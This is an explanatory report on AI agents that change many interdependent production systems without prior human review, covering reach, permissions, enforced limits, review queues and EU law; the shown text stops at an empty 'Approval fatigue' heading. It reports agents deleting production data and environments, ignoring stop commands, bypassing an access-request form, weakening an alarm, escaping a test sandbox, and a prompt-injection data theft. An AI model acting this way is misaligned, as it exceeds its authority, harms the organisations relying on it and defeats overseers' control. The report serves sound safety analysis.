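# AI systems that change many connected systems within minutes, without human review

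## What it means for an AI system to manage many systems at once

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or calling other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Companies now let agents change production systems, which are the live systems that users depend on. An AI manager is an agent, or a group of agents directed by one agent, with standing authority to change several systems that depend on each other. It can change many connected systems within minutes, and people may learn of an error only after it has spread.

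An agent can change only what its permissions allow. A permission is a rule about which account may read or change particular data or settings, and the software that holds them checks the rule at every attempt. An administrator attaches permissions to the agent's account, much as for an employee. Some companies let the agent use an account that people or other programs already use, while others create one for it. Microsoft created one for Scout, an office agent it introduced in June 2026. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft puts Scout at the center* (2026) relays the company's statement that Scout has its own identity and that its credentials cover only the task at hand.

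An agent can affect more systems than it has permission to change, because an organisation's systems depend on each other. In an online shop, for example, the login system looks up each customer in a database, and the payment system charges a card and then writes the order into the same database. An agent that breaks the database therefore also breaks login and payments, even if it has no permission to change either.

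Such dependencies extend across companies, and few people know all of them. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft disrupted email and other services for about 24 hours. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor an AI agent had caused it. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* recounts that Brazil's National Council of Justice had to suspend procedural deadlines nationwide because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents.

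### Three changes in three minutes

In this invented example, an online shop tells an agent to cut its cloud bill and lets it change settings in the database, the software that passes requests between systems, and the monitoring. The agent makes three changes on a quiet afternoon.

- **14:00, the database.** It can handle 1,000 queries a second, and the busiest hour of the past month brought 240. The agent moves it to a cheaper machine that handles 500.
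- **14:02, the retry limit.** A retry is a repeat attempt after a request fails. One shared setting allows a single retry. When a brief network fault makes both attempts fail, the nightly accounting job starts again from the beginning, and the shop pays for the machine time twice. The agent raises the limit to three retries.
- **14:03, the alarm threshold.** If more than 2% of requests fail for one minute, monitoring alerts an engineer and switches on detailed logging, which the cloud provider bills by volume. Every alarm of the past month turned out to be a passing blip. The agent changes one minute to fifteen.

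At 19:30, the busiest time of the day, the network drops out for a few seconds. Requests fail and the shop's programs send them again. The new database can handle 500 attempts a second. The 240 requests arriving each second become at most 480 attempts if the programs retry once, but up to 960 if they retry three times. Once the database is overloaded, it answers so late that the programs have already timed out and sent their queries again. The overload therefore continues after the network recovers, because the database is using its capacity on answers that no program is waiting for.

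| Settings in force | Queries the database can handle per second | Most attempts per second at the peak | After a brief network fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 480 | Recovers |
| Smaller database only | 500 | 480 | Recovers, narrowly |
| More retries only | 1,000 | 960 | Recovers, narrowly |
| Both | 500 | 960 | Stays overloaded |

Customers cannot log in. Some pay but get no order, because the payment system charges the card before it writes to the database. The engineer does not learn of the problem until 19:45 because of the new alarm threshold, which was harmless while the other settings kept the shop running.

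A reviewer looking at these changes one at a time would probably have approved all of them. They needed review as a coordinated change, meaning a set of changes to several systems that people can only judge as a whole. Three human teams could have caused the same outage, but they would have been less likely to act in the same three minutes, and somebody might have mentioned the smaller database to whoever was about to raise the retry limit.

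The example also complicates the worry about speed, because the agent finished in three minutes but the harm came more than five hours later, with no visible sign in between. The chance to prevent harm depends on the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of a harmful change and the moment its harm is done. Here the first sign was customers failing to log in, so the window was close to zero despite the long delay. In TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, Petr Svoboda, the founder of a software company, imagines a similar case in which a logistics system adjusts its own scheduling in a few minutes, and eight hours pass before anyone finds that it has been calculating customs tariffs wrongly. Both cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the mechanism but give no evidence of how often it occurs.

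### Scripts, coding assistants and software that manages staff

Ordinary automation can also do damage quickly, but a colleague can read a fixed script in advance and know which commands will run. An agent gets a goal instead of a list of commands. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes the flexibility of agents to this difference. The flexibility also makes review harder. A person who approves "cut the cloud bill" may not know that the shop has a retry limit, and has not approved changing it.

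A coding assistant also differs in that a programmer decides whether to apply the changes it proposes. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction. People can review the output of a system that only produces text or images before using it, but an agent's failure may cause harm without anyone having a chance to intervene. The same model can underlie both, and a coding assistant becomes an agent once it has permission to apply its own changes.

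In this report, an AI manager is an AI system that manages databases, accounts, settings and code. People also use "AI management" for software that assigns shifts or rates drivers, but that software manages people and raises questions of fairness and labour law.

### How much authority companies already grant

Office software has the largest numbers. In June, Microsoft (2026) introduced a class of always-on agents that act without a fresh prompt each time, within permissions that the user and the organisation set. According to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026), one of them, Autopilot, began to reach early-access customers on 17 November. It works across email, chat, stored files and business websites. In one demonstration, it fills in an expense claim from receipts in the user's inbox and checks with the user before submitting it. Administrators can relax that kind of check,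 because their controls include whether the agent's actions get automatic approval, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026).

Microsoft also says that its platform for administering agents already holds more than 50 million of them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). This is a count of agents, not AI managers, and it doesn't show how many can change more than one system. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the same November conference that controls are needed because nobody can trust a technology this powerful by default, and that he proposed separating the intelligence a company buys from the authority it grants.

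Agents that look after cloud systems come closer to the invented shop. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March, claiming that it "resolves and proactively prevents incidents". But the product page describes a more limited role, in which the agent investigates an alert and supplies the root cause and "actions for resolution", which somebody must then carry out. In June AWS added an agent for cloud costs. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches FinOps agent for AI cost governance* (2026) describes its work as governing costs and detecting unusual spending, which is less drastic than resizing databases.

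These lines of work are now merging. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that at its next annual conference AWS released a successor, Ops Agent, which can review changes before they go live and help resolve failures, with networking and cost functions in preview. A single product is therefore starting to cover the areas that the shop's agent combined. Agents from different vendors have also started to work together. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* reports that the monitoring company New Relic has linked its own agent to DevOps Agent so that the two can exchange performance data and permission rules during an outage.

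In programming, the path from an agent's code to a live service is getting shorter. A new version of AWS Amplify, presented at AWS re:Invent, lets developers use coding agents to go all the way to a running application, with gradual release and rollback if something fails. At the same conference, Martin Beeby of AWS said that Amazon teams reorganised around agents saw a median fourfold improvement in speed, and that dozens of teams now release code at least ten times faster than in 2025. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) notes that he gave no further details of the study, so the figures deserve some caution. Even so, faster releases may mean much more code for human reviewers to read. A survey by New Relic, which sells tools for finding software incidents, found that 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code as higher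 quality during review, but 78% saw more incidents after release.

Some large customers are holding back. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines keeps its agents under human supervision and that Cox Automotive paused its wider AI rollout to build identity controls first. TechRadar's *‘We're building the foundation for the agentic era’* (2026) quotes Garman conceding that companies which cannot trust agents to behave as expected will only give them "small, constrained tasks". Most of these products therefore do not yet offer a full AI manager with unrestricted control over databases, permissions and code. But customers can already buy the components, and often a single setting determines whether an agent asks for approval before acting.

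### The argument for prior review

Prior review means that a person approves a change before it takes effect, rather than watching it happen or checking it afterwards.

1. The agent's reach covers systems that depend on each other. Reach means everything its permissions let it alter, directly or through systems that depend on what it alters.
2. The agent can finish before a person can notice, understand and act.
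3. Its errors spread from one system to the next, or strike several systems together.
4. The record may not show what happened.
5. Some effects are beyond anyone's power to undo.
6. The agent may alter the safeguards, or itself.

Therefore, granting this authority without prior review carries a risk of large loss that later correction cannot remove.

Irreversibility matters most, because if people could undo every effect, a fast and far-reaching mistake would be only an expensive nuisance. In the shop, an engineer can restore all three settings and refund the customers who paid for nothing, but cannot recover the evening's lost sales. A hospital that could not order medicine that night would have suffered a more serious loss. Gaps in the record and changes to safeguards make matters worse, but the argument does not strictly depend on them. The shop's agent changed a safeguard when it raised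 the alarm threshold. It needed no hostile motive to do so, since alarms cost money and its goal was to save money.

The conclusion is about what could happen and on what scale, not how often it happens, for which there is little evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can pass between agents working together and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, but say that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems remains limited. Their report draws on material published before December 2025, so it predates all the product releases described above.

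### The case against waiting for a person

Critics of prior review reply that well-built automation is often safer than a tired human approver, and that delay also does harm. Madhu Balaji of AWS gives the example of an engineer woken by an alarm at 2 AM, who must gather data from several sources and trace the dependencies between services. He says this "routinely takes hours" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026), during which the service stays down. AWS sells automation for this work, but Balaji's description of what the engineer faces is plausible.

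Rahul Chandel, an engineering leader who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, goes further in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. He describes fraud detectors that flag a threat in milliseconds and then wait days for a compliance officer, and he wants the rules built into the software so that they apply at the same speed. He says such systems have proved more reliable than manual review, but he gives no figures. One reader objected that this puts the governor inside the system it governs. Chandel answered that people would still write the rules, and that the software should halt and call a person in any high-stakes case. His answer concedes much of the argument for prior review, which is mainly about high-stakes cases.

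Svoboda's position is harder to dismiss. According to TechFinitive, he argues that requiring human approval for every action recreates the queue that automation was meant to remove, and that people should instead decide in advance which kinds of change an agent may make and under what conditions. People would still exercise judgement, but earlier. However, sensible rules could have allowed each of the shop's three changes individually. The rules would also need to cover combinations of changes, and somebody would have to identify the dangerous ones beforehand.

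A rough sum shows where the two sides part. Suppose a change has probability *q* of being harmful, a reviewer catches a share *c* of the harmful ones, each one that gets through causes a loss *L* that nobody can repair, and waiting for the reviewer costs *d* per change. Review is then worth its cost when

*q* × *c* × *L* > *d*.

If one change in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones, and the irreparable loss is $5 million (all invented figures), review is worth up to $150 per change. That easily justifies a short wait before a routine database resize, but not a ten-minute wait during an outage that costs $1,000 a minute. Critics of review are pointing to a small *c* and a large *d*, and defenders to a large *L*, so both can be right about different changes. A reviewer who saw each of the shop's three changes separately would have had a *c* close to zero, even if well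 rested.

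## Permissions and how far one agent's changes can reach

An agent proves which account it is using with a credential, such as a password, key or token. Its direct reach is the set of systems its credentials let it change. Its total reach, which engineers also call the "blast radius", adds every system that depends on those directly or indirectly.

Suppose the online shop runs five services. As before, login and payment both depend on the database, and payment also needs a logged-in customer. Dispatch ships whatever payment has marked as paid. Product search uses its own copy of the catalogue, so it and the other services don't depend on each other. The table shows how far an agent's changes can reach if the shop gives it a credential for only one service.

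| Service the credential covers | Direct reach | Services that depend on it | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 1 | Login, payment, dispatch | 4 |
| Login | 1 | Payment, dispatch | 3 |
| Payment | 1 | Dispatch | 2 |
| Dispatch | 1 | None | 1 |
| Product search | 1 | None | 1 |

In every row, the agent can directly alter one service, so a list of its permissions would not show the difference in total reach. An agent with credentials for both dispatch and search can directly alter twice as many services as one with credentials for only the database, but its changes can reach half as many in total.

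Total reach is an upper limit, because a service can sometimes keep working after another service it depends on fails. If the login service keeps a recent copy of the customer list, customers can still log in for a while after the database fails. The shop can therefore reduce an agent's reach by making the shop's services less dependent on each other, without withdrawing any of the agent's permissions.

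The table also assumes that the agent cannot get any other credentials. For example, a programmer might have left an administrator's key to the database in the search service's settings file. An agent that can read this file can use the key, which extends its total reach from one service to all five. Measuring reach therefore requires counting the credentials an agent can find as well as those it was given. An agent that can edit the permission rules has no fixed reach, because it can give itself more access.

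### How reach outgrows what people intended

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it work through an employee's account. But employers give engineers broad rights on the assumption that they will use them sparingly. Bai (2026), in *Amazon*, reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, considers it a decisive difference that people fear losing their jobs or going to prison and agents do not. An essay published by O'Reilly points out that a rogue employee can also only do damage as fast as they can type, and only in systems they know how to use. Matt Garman of AWS wrote in November 2026 that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the employee it works for, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). He expects many jobs to require fewer permissions, but the maximum is still very high if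 the employee is a senior engineer.

A credential may also allow more than its label suggests. An agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a startup, using a token that somebody had created to manage web domains and left in an unrelated file (flyingpenguin, *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground*).

Permissions also tend to outlast the task that required them. Suppose an engineer lets the shop's agent delete old tables for a clean-up in March. Nothing breaks if the permission stays, so nobody removes it. When somebody asks the agent in November to save on storage, it can still delete tables. Companies have a growing number of accounts like the agent's to track. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in accounts that belong to software, according to ITPro.

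Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from AWS and SANS specialists, who warn against giving one agent the combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to send messages outside the company. An agent with all three may read an email that contains hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and follow them by looking up the customer list and sending it to the attacker. Three administrators could each approve one of these permissions for a good reason without noticing that together they make this attack possible.

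### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. In mid-December, an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours after engineers let Kiro make changes. Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which the service ran.

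Employees told the newspaper, as Landymore relays in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. They also said the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which the usual procedure called for. One senior employee said there had been at least two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

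In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named bundle of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said that only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, had failed, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. According to Landymore and PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the company had told the Financial Times that Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action", that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence".

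Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The dispute is about which part of the company had the outage, and it doesn't settle what the AI tool did there.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Both describe an agent working with an engineer's unusually broad permissions, and Amazon's rebuttal doesn't describe the change or dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. They disagree mostly about whether to call the permissions or the agent the cause. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, but a careful engineer with the same role, making the change by hand, would probably not have deleted the environment either. Amazon is right that a person could have made this mistake, but one outage can't show whether a person would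 have been as likely to make it. Neither side is neutral, since the employees are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro to customers.

It is less clear why the approval was missing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study that classified 695 incidents, says that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which could suggest that the agent defeated a control. In the employees' account, however, the engineers went ahead without asking anyone. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the earlier sign-off was a custom that people could skip.

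The harm was also limited because the affected service was a cost-reporting tool, which few other systems are likely to depend on. Amazon says that computing, storage and databases kept working. The same decision could have done far more damage in an environment that other services relied on.

### Amazon's rules after further outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week at Amazon's retail business in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, an internal briefing described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed new uses of generative AI as a contributing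 factor.

Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. But whatever role AI played, Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let a user error have a "broader impact than it should have".

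Amazon does seem to have tightened its rules in another way. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. These reports rely on internal documents, but they are compatible with Amazon's denial, because a rule for 335 important systems can apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule is also better than one for AI-assisted changes alone, because the damage from a bad change depends on which services rely on the system, and a person's bad change can break them too.

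### Limits in the prompt and limits in the system

A company can write "never delete production data" in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. This makes the agent less likely to attempt a deletion. If the company also configures the database to refuse deletions from the agent's account, an attempt will fail.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. Suppose agents disregard the instruction on one in 10,000 of the occasions when deleting something would help them finish a task (an invented figure), and that these occasions are independent of each other. After 10,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one deletion is

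1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A large fleet of agents could get through that many occasions quickly. Agents have also ignored bans in real use. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that it had acted without permission. If the database had enforced the freeze, the deletion would have failed.

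The AWS and SANS specialists write, "The model is never the control." Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) explains how AWS would apply this to reading data. When an employee signs in, they get a token that records their department. The token is sent with the employee's request to the agent and then to the database, which returns only the records that this department may see. If an attacker persuades the agent to ask for more, the database still withholds the other records. AWS notes that its document store needs more care because the application does the filtering, and it recommends separate stores where a company needs strict isolation.

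AWS introduced a more general product, Greenlight, in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight checks each tool call an agent makes and denies access unless a rule allows it. The checks run outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot change them. Greenlight also uses automated reasoning, which deduces what follows from a set of rules, to find rules that contradict each other and ways to reach resources outside the approved access. It could therefore catch some of the dangerous combinations that separate administrators miss.

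AWS says a mathematical proof makes repeated testing of a rule unnecessary (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). But a proof that an agent will obey a rule doesn't show that the rule is good, and the shop's agent could have made all three of its changes under sensible rules. Greenlight is still in preview and doesn't yet support systems of several agents.

Prompts remain useful alongside enforced limits. Brandwine says that an agent told to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, even without an attacker. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that if the system simply refuses, the agent tries to reach the same goal by other means. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) adds that Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent why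 the deletion would cause an outage. Amazon therefore combines several measures, which Bai lists as outright bans on certain destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower rules generated for the task.

Brandwine's example, which comes from Amazon's own security department, closely resembles what the employees said about Kiro. It makes "coincidence" a less convincing description of the agent's part in the December outage, though it doesn't confirm the employees' account.

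### The objection that this is ordinary access control

Companies have dealt with overly powerful accounts for decades, and some specialists largely agree with the view that an agent is just one more account to restrict. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, said in 2025 that agents don't change the basics of security, according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*. She added that the basics matter even more when no person is involved, because things can go wrong much faster.

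Some accidents fit the sceptic's view well. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website when it began destroying the live site's network, services and database. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) traces this to a setup mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. An ordinary script with the same wrong information could have done the same damage. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish.

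Ordinary access control has benefited from people leaving most of their permissions unused. An employee may not know that they can change a certain system, and usually gives up or asks a colleague when a system refuses them. An agent may keep looking for another way to get access. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to.

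More capable models have gone further in tests, using openings that the testers had not meant to leave. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and break into the AI company Hugging Face. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an unintended internet connection and used it to look up answers. OpenAI's models were working on a cybersecurity challenge, so their case is weak evidence of how often an office agent would attack anything.

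The sceptic is therefore right about the remedies, and Amazon could have prevented the Kiro outage with a correctly configured role. But with agents, a company can rely less on permissions going unused. A forgotten key in a settings file was always a weakness, but it is more serious when an agent reads every file in search of a way to finish its task. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS told the same 2025 panel as Herzog that an agent looks like "a potential insider threat", which seems a better comparison than a script.

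### Least privilege and what it costs

The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. Companies often combine it with short-lived credentials, which stop working after minutes or hours, so nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

An example in Biometric Update shows how narrow an agent's authority can be. An employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The system checks that she may request it, shows her exactly what the agent will submit, and waits for her to confirm. It then records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a request for viewing access. The agent can use this authority once, and it expires if unused. Rules can limit amounts as well as actions. Neha Rungta of AWS gives the example of a company deciding whether its support agent may refund $100 or $200 without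 asking.

This works well for a task that somebody can describe in advance, but an AI manager often discovers what it needs along the way. Suppose the shop's agent examines 20 systems, finds that it could save money in 12 of them, and has to request a new permission for each of those 12. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each request, the requests take two hours, even if the agent's own work takes only minutes. The shop could grant permission for all 20 systems at the start, but it would give up much of the protection. According to Bai, Brandwine acknowledges that users want broad permissions and security teams want narrow ones, and says the right balance depends on the user's role and how much risk the company accepts.

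Short-lived credentials take less effort, since software can issue them automatically, but they do little to prevent a fast mistake. The shop's agent made its three changes in three minutes, so a credential that expires after 15 minutes would not have stopped it. Short expiry times mainly protect the shop against stolen credentials and permissions that someone forgot to remove.

The shop could also divide the job among three agents, one each for the database, the retry limit and the alarms. Each would have less reach than the original agent. But if a fourth agent directs them, its reach includes everything the other three can affect. AWS now offers a separate identity for every agent and sub-agent, according to ITPro. This should make it easier to restrict or shut off one of them, but it doesn't reduce their combined reach. Large companies also run agents on several clouds, each with its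 own controls, and Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester told Observer that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together.

Least privilege can remove only the access that a job does not need. An agent that coordinates the database, the traffic between services and the monitoring needs access to all three, so the organization needs another way to catch a harmful combination of changes.

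## Human review and the time it takes

The obvious way to catch a harmful combination of changes is to have a person look at it before it takes effect (prior review), while the agent is acting (live supervision) or afterwards (later inspection).

An engineer at the online shop could have read the agent's three proposed settings at 14:03 and approved or rejected them. Under live supervision, the engineer would have watched the agent make the changes, seen nothing go wrong, and probably gone back to other work. An inspection the next morning would have come too late to help that evening's customers, though it might have prevented a second outage. Prior review delays every change, including the good ones. Live supervision avoids this delay but works only if the person is fast enough.

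### How fast a supervisor has to be

Live supervision can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < intervention window.

The time to detect starts at the first visible sign of trouble, when the intervention window also opens, and ends when a person notices that sign. The person then has to work out what is going wrong and stop it. If the shop's engineer needs two minutes to notice, five to understand and one to act, the total is eight minutes, which is quick for someone with other work to do.

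Wang and colleagues report that the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen would have had only that long to read the command, realise that it affected the live system and stop it.

When harm builds up over minutes, a supervisor can limit it even if they can't prevent it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error in 2012 and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff halted the trading. The software was ordinary automation, not an AI agent. If the loss grew evenly, halting the trading after eight minutes would have limited it to about $78 million.

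Even a person who notices and understands a problem at once may not be able to act quickly enough to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who saw an agent start deleting her emails in bulk. The agent continued despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

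When harm builds over days or weeks, a person usually has time to intervene. In another of the study's cases, an AI agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers kept talking it into lower prices and free goods until the venture went broke. Anyone who read the sales records once a day could have stepped in. But slow harm sometimes has no early signs. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds websites, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw before anyone noticed, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

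### What the 695 incidents show

These cases come from the Carnegie Mellon study of November 2026, which drew 950 candidates from two public collections of AI incidents with 3,754 records between them. It then checked the linked news reports and kept the 695 cases in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. The study sorted the failures into 12 kinds, allowing several per incident. It rated each agent's autonomy as low if a person took part at every step, and as high if the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or watched.

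In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent had high autonomy in 54 of them. In 42 incidents, somebody tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the task to a person. The agent had high autonomy in only 17 of those. Many of the rest involved chatbots that carried on after a user objected.

The paper warns that its counts describe what the press and the public have reported, not how common each failure is. Severe failures and consumer products probably get more coverage, and companies rarely publish the mistakes they catch. High autonomy and late intervention are also linked partly by definition, since a person who takes part at every step can normally object at the next one.

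The study also can't show whether prior review works better than live supervision, because it gives the same high rating to an agent whose plan a person approved in advance and to one whose user saw only a summary afterwards. It is better evidence of how interventions fail. At one financial firm, somebody tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records with a request that looked like routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

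### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on live supervision. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar control that halts it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations.

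These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The online shop's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but an agent that served as a safety component of a power grid would. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve actions in advance. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does say that oversight should be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could argue that fast, irreversible actions need prior approval, since a stop button would not have helped PocketOS.

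### The queue in front of the reviewer

Prior review doesn't depend on the intervention window, because nothing happens until the reviewer decides. Its price is delay, and the delay grows much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle 6 changes an hour on average, and agents submit *λ* changes an hour. The average time from submission to decision, in hours, is then

*W* = 1 / (6 − *λ*).

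| Changes submitted per hour | Average time from submission to decision |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 10 hours |
| 6 or more | Grows without limit |

The wait is long at 5.9 changes an hour even though the reviewer can keep up on average. The reviewer is idle whenever the queue is empty and can't use that time later, and when several changes arrive together, there is almost no spare capacity to clear them.

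The formula assumes one reviewer who takes changes in order and works without breaks. It also assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the wait would fall to 35 minutes at 5 changes an hour and about 5 hours at 5.9. But agents often submit changes in bursts, which makes the wait longer. The figures are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts with an empty queue won't see a 10-hour wait on the first day.

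Hiring a second reviewer to share the queue cuts the average wait at 5.9 changes an hour from 10 hours to about 13 minutes. But the company can add agents more easily than reviewers. If it doubles the number of agents, so that they submit 11.8 changes an hour, the average wait with two reviewers rises to about 5 hours.

A single reviewer can shorten the wait almost as much, to about 10 minutes at 5.9 changes an hour, by spending five minutes on each change instead of ten. Any downside of the shorter reviews would not show up in the company's queue statistics.

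### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

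By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. As a result, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers took over part of the work.

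The quality measures hardly changed. He and his colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. This is decent evidence against the fear that less thorough review would quickly let through a lot of bad code.

The flat share of changes that were reverted is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. A revert happens only if somebody notices the error and chooses to undo the change rather than write a fix on top of it. The researchers looked for extra bug fixes after AI-written changes and found none, but they describe that check as coarse. Because the number of changes grew, a flat share also means more reverts in total. The researchers also had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

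Rare disasters are the main reason for prior review, but they would barely show up in these figures. If one pull request in 10,000 were seriously harmful, the same invented rate used earlier, the study would contain about 20 such pull requests. Reviewers could have missed all 20 without visibly changing the revert rate.

The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may not have changed as much. But public code shows a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from AI developers and large organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written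 ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code may need more time for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He et al. found no extra rounds, but it did find that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

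### Approval fatigue

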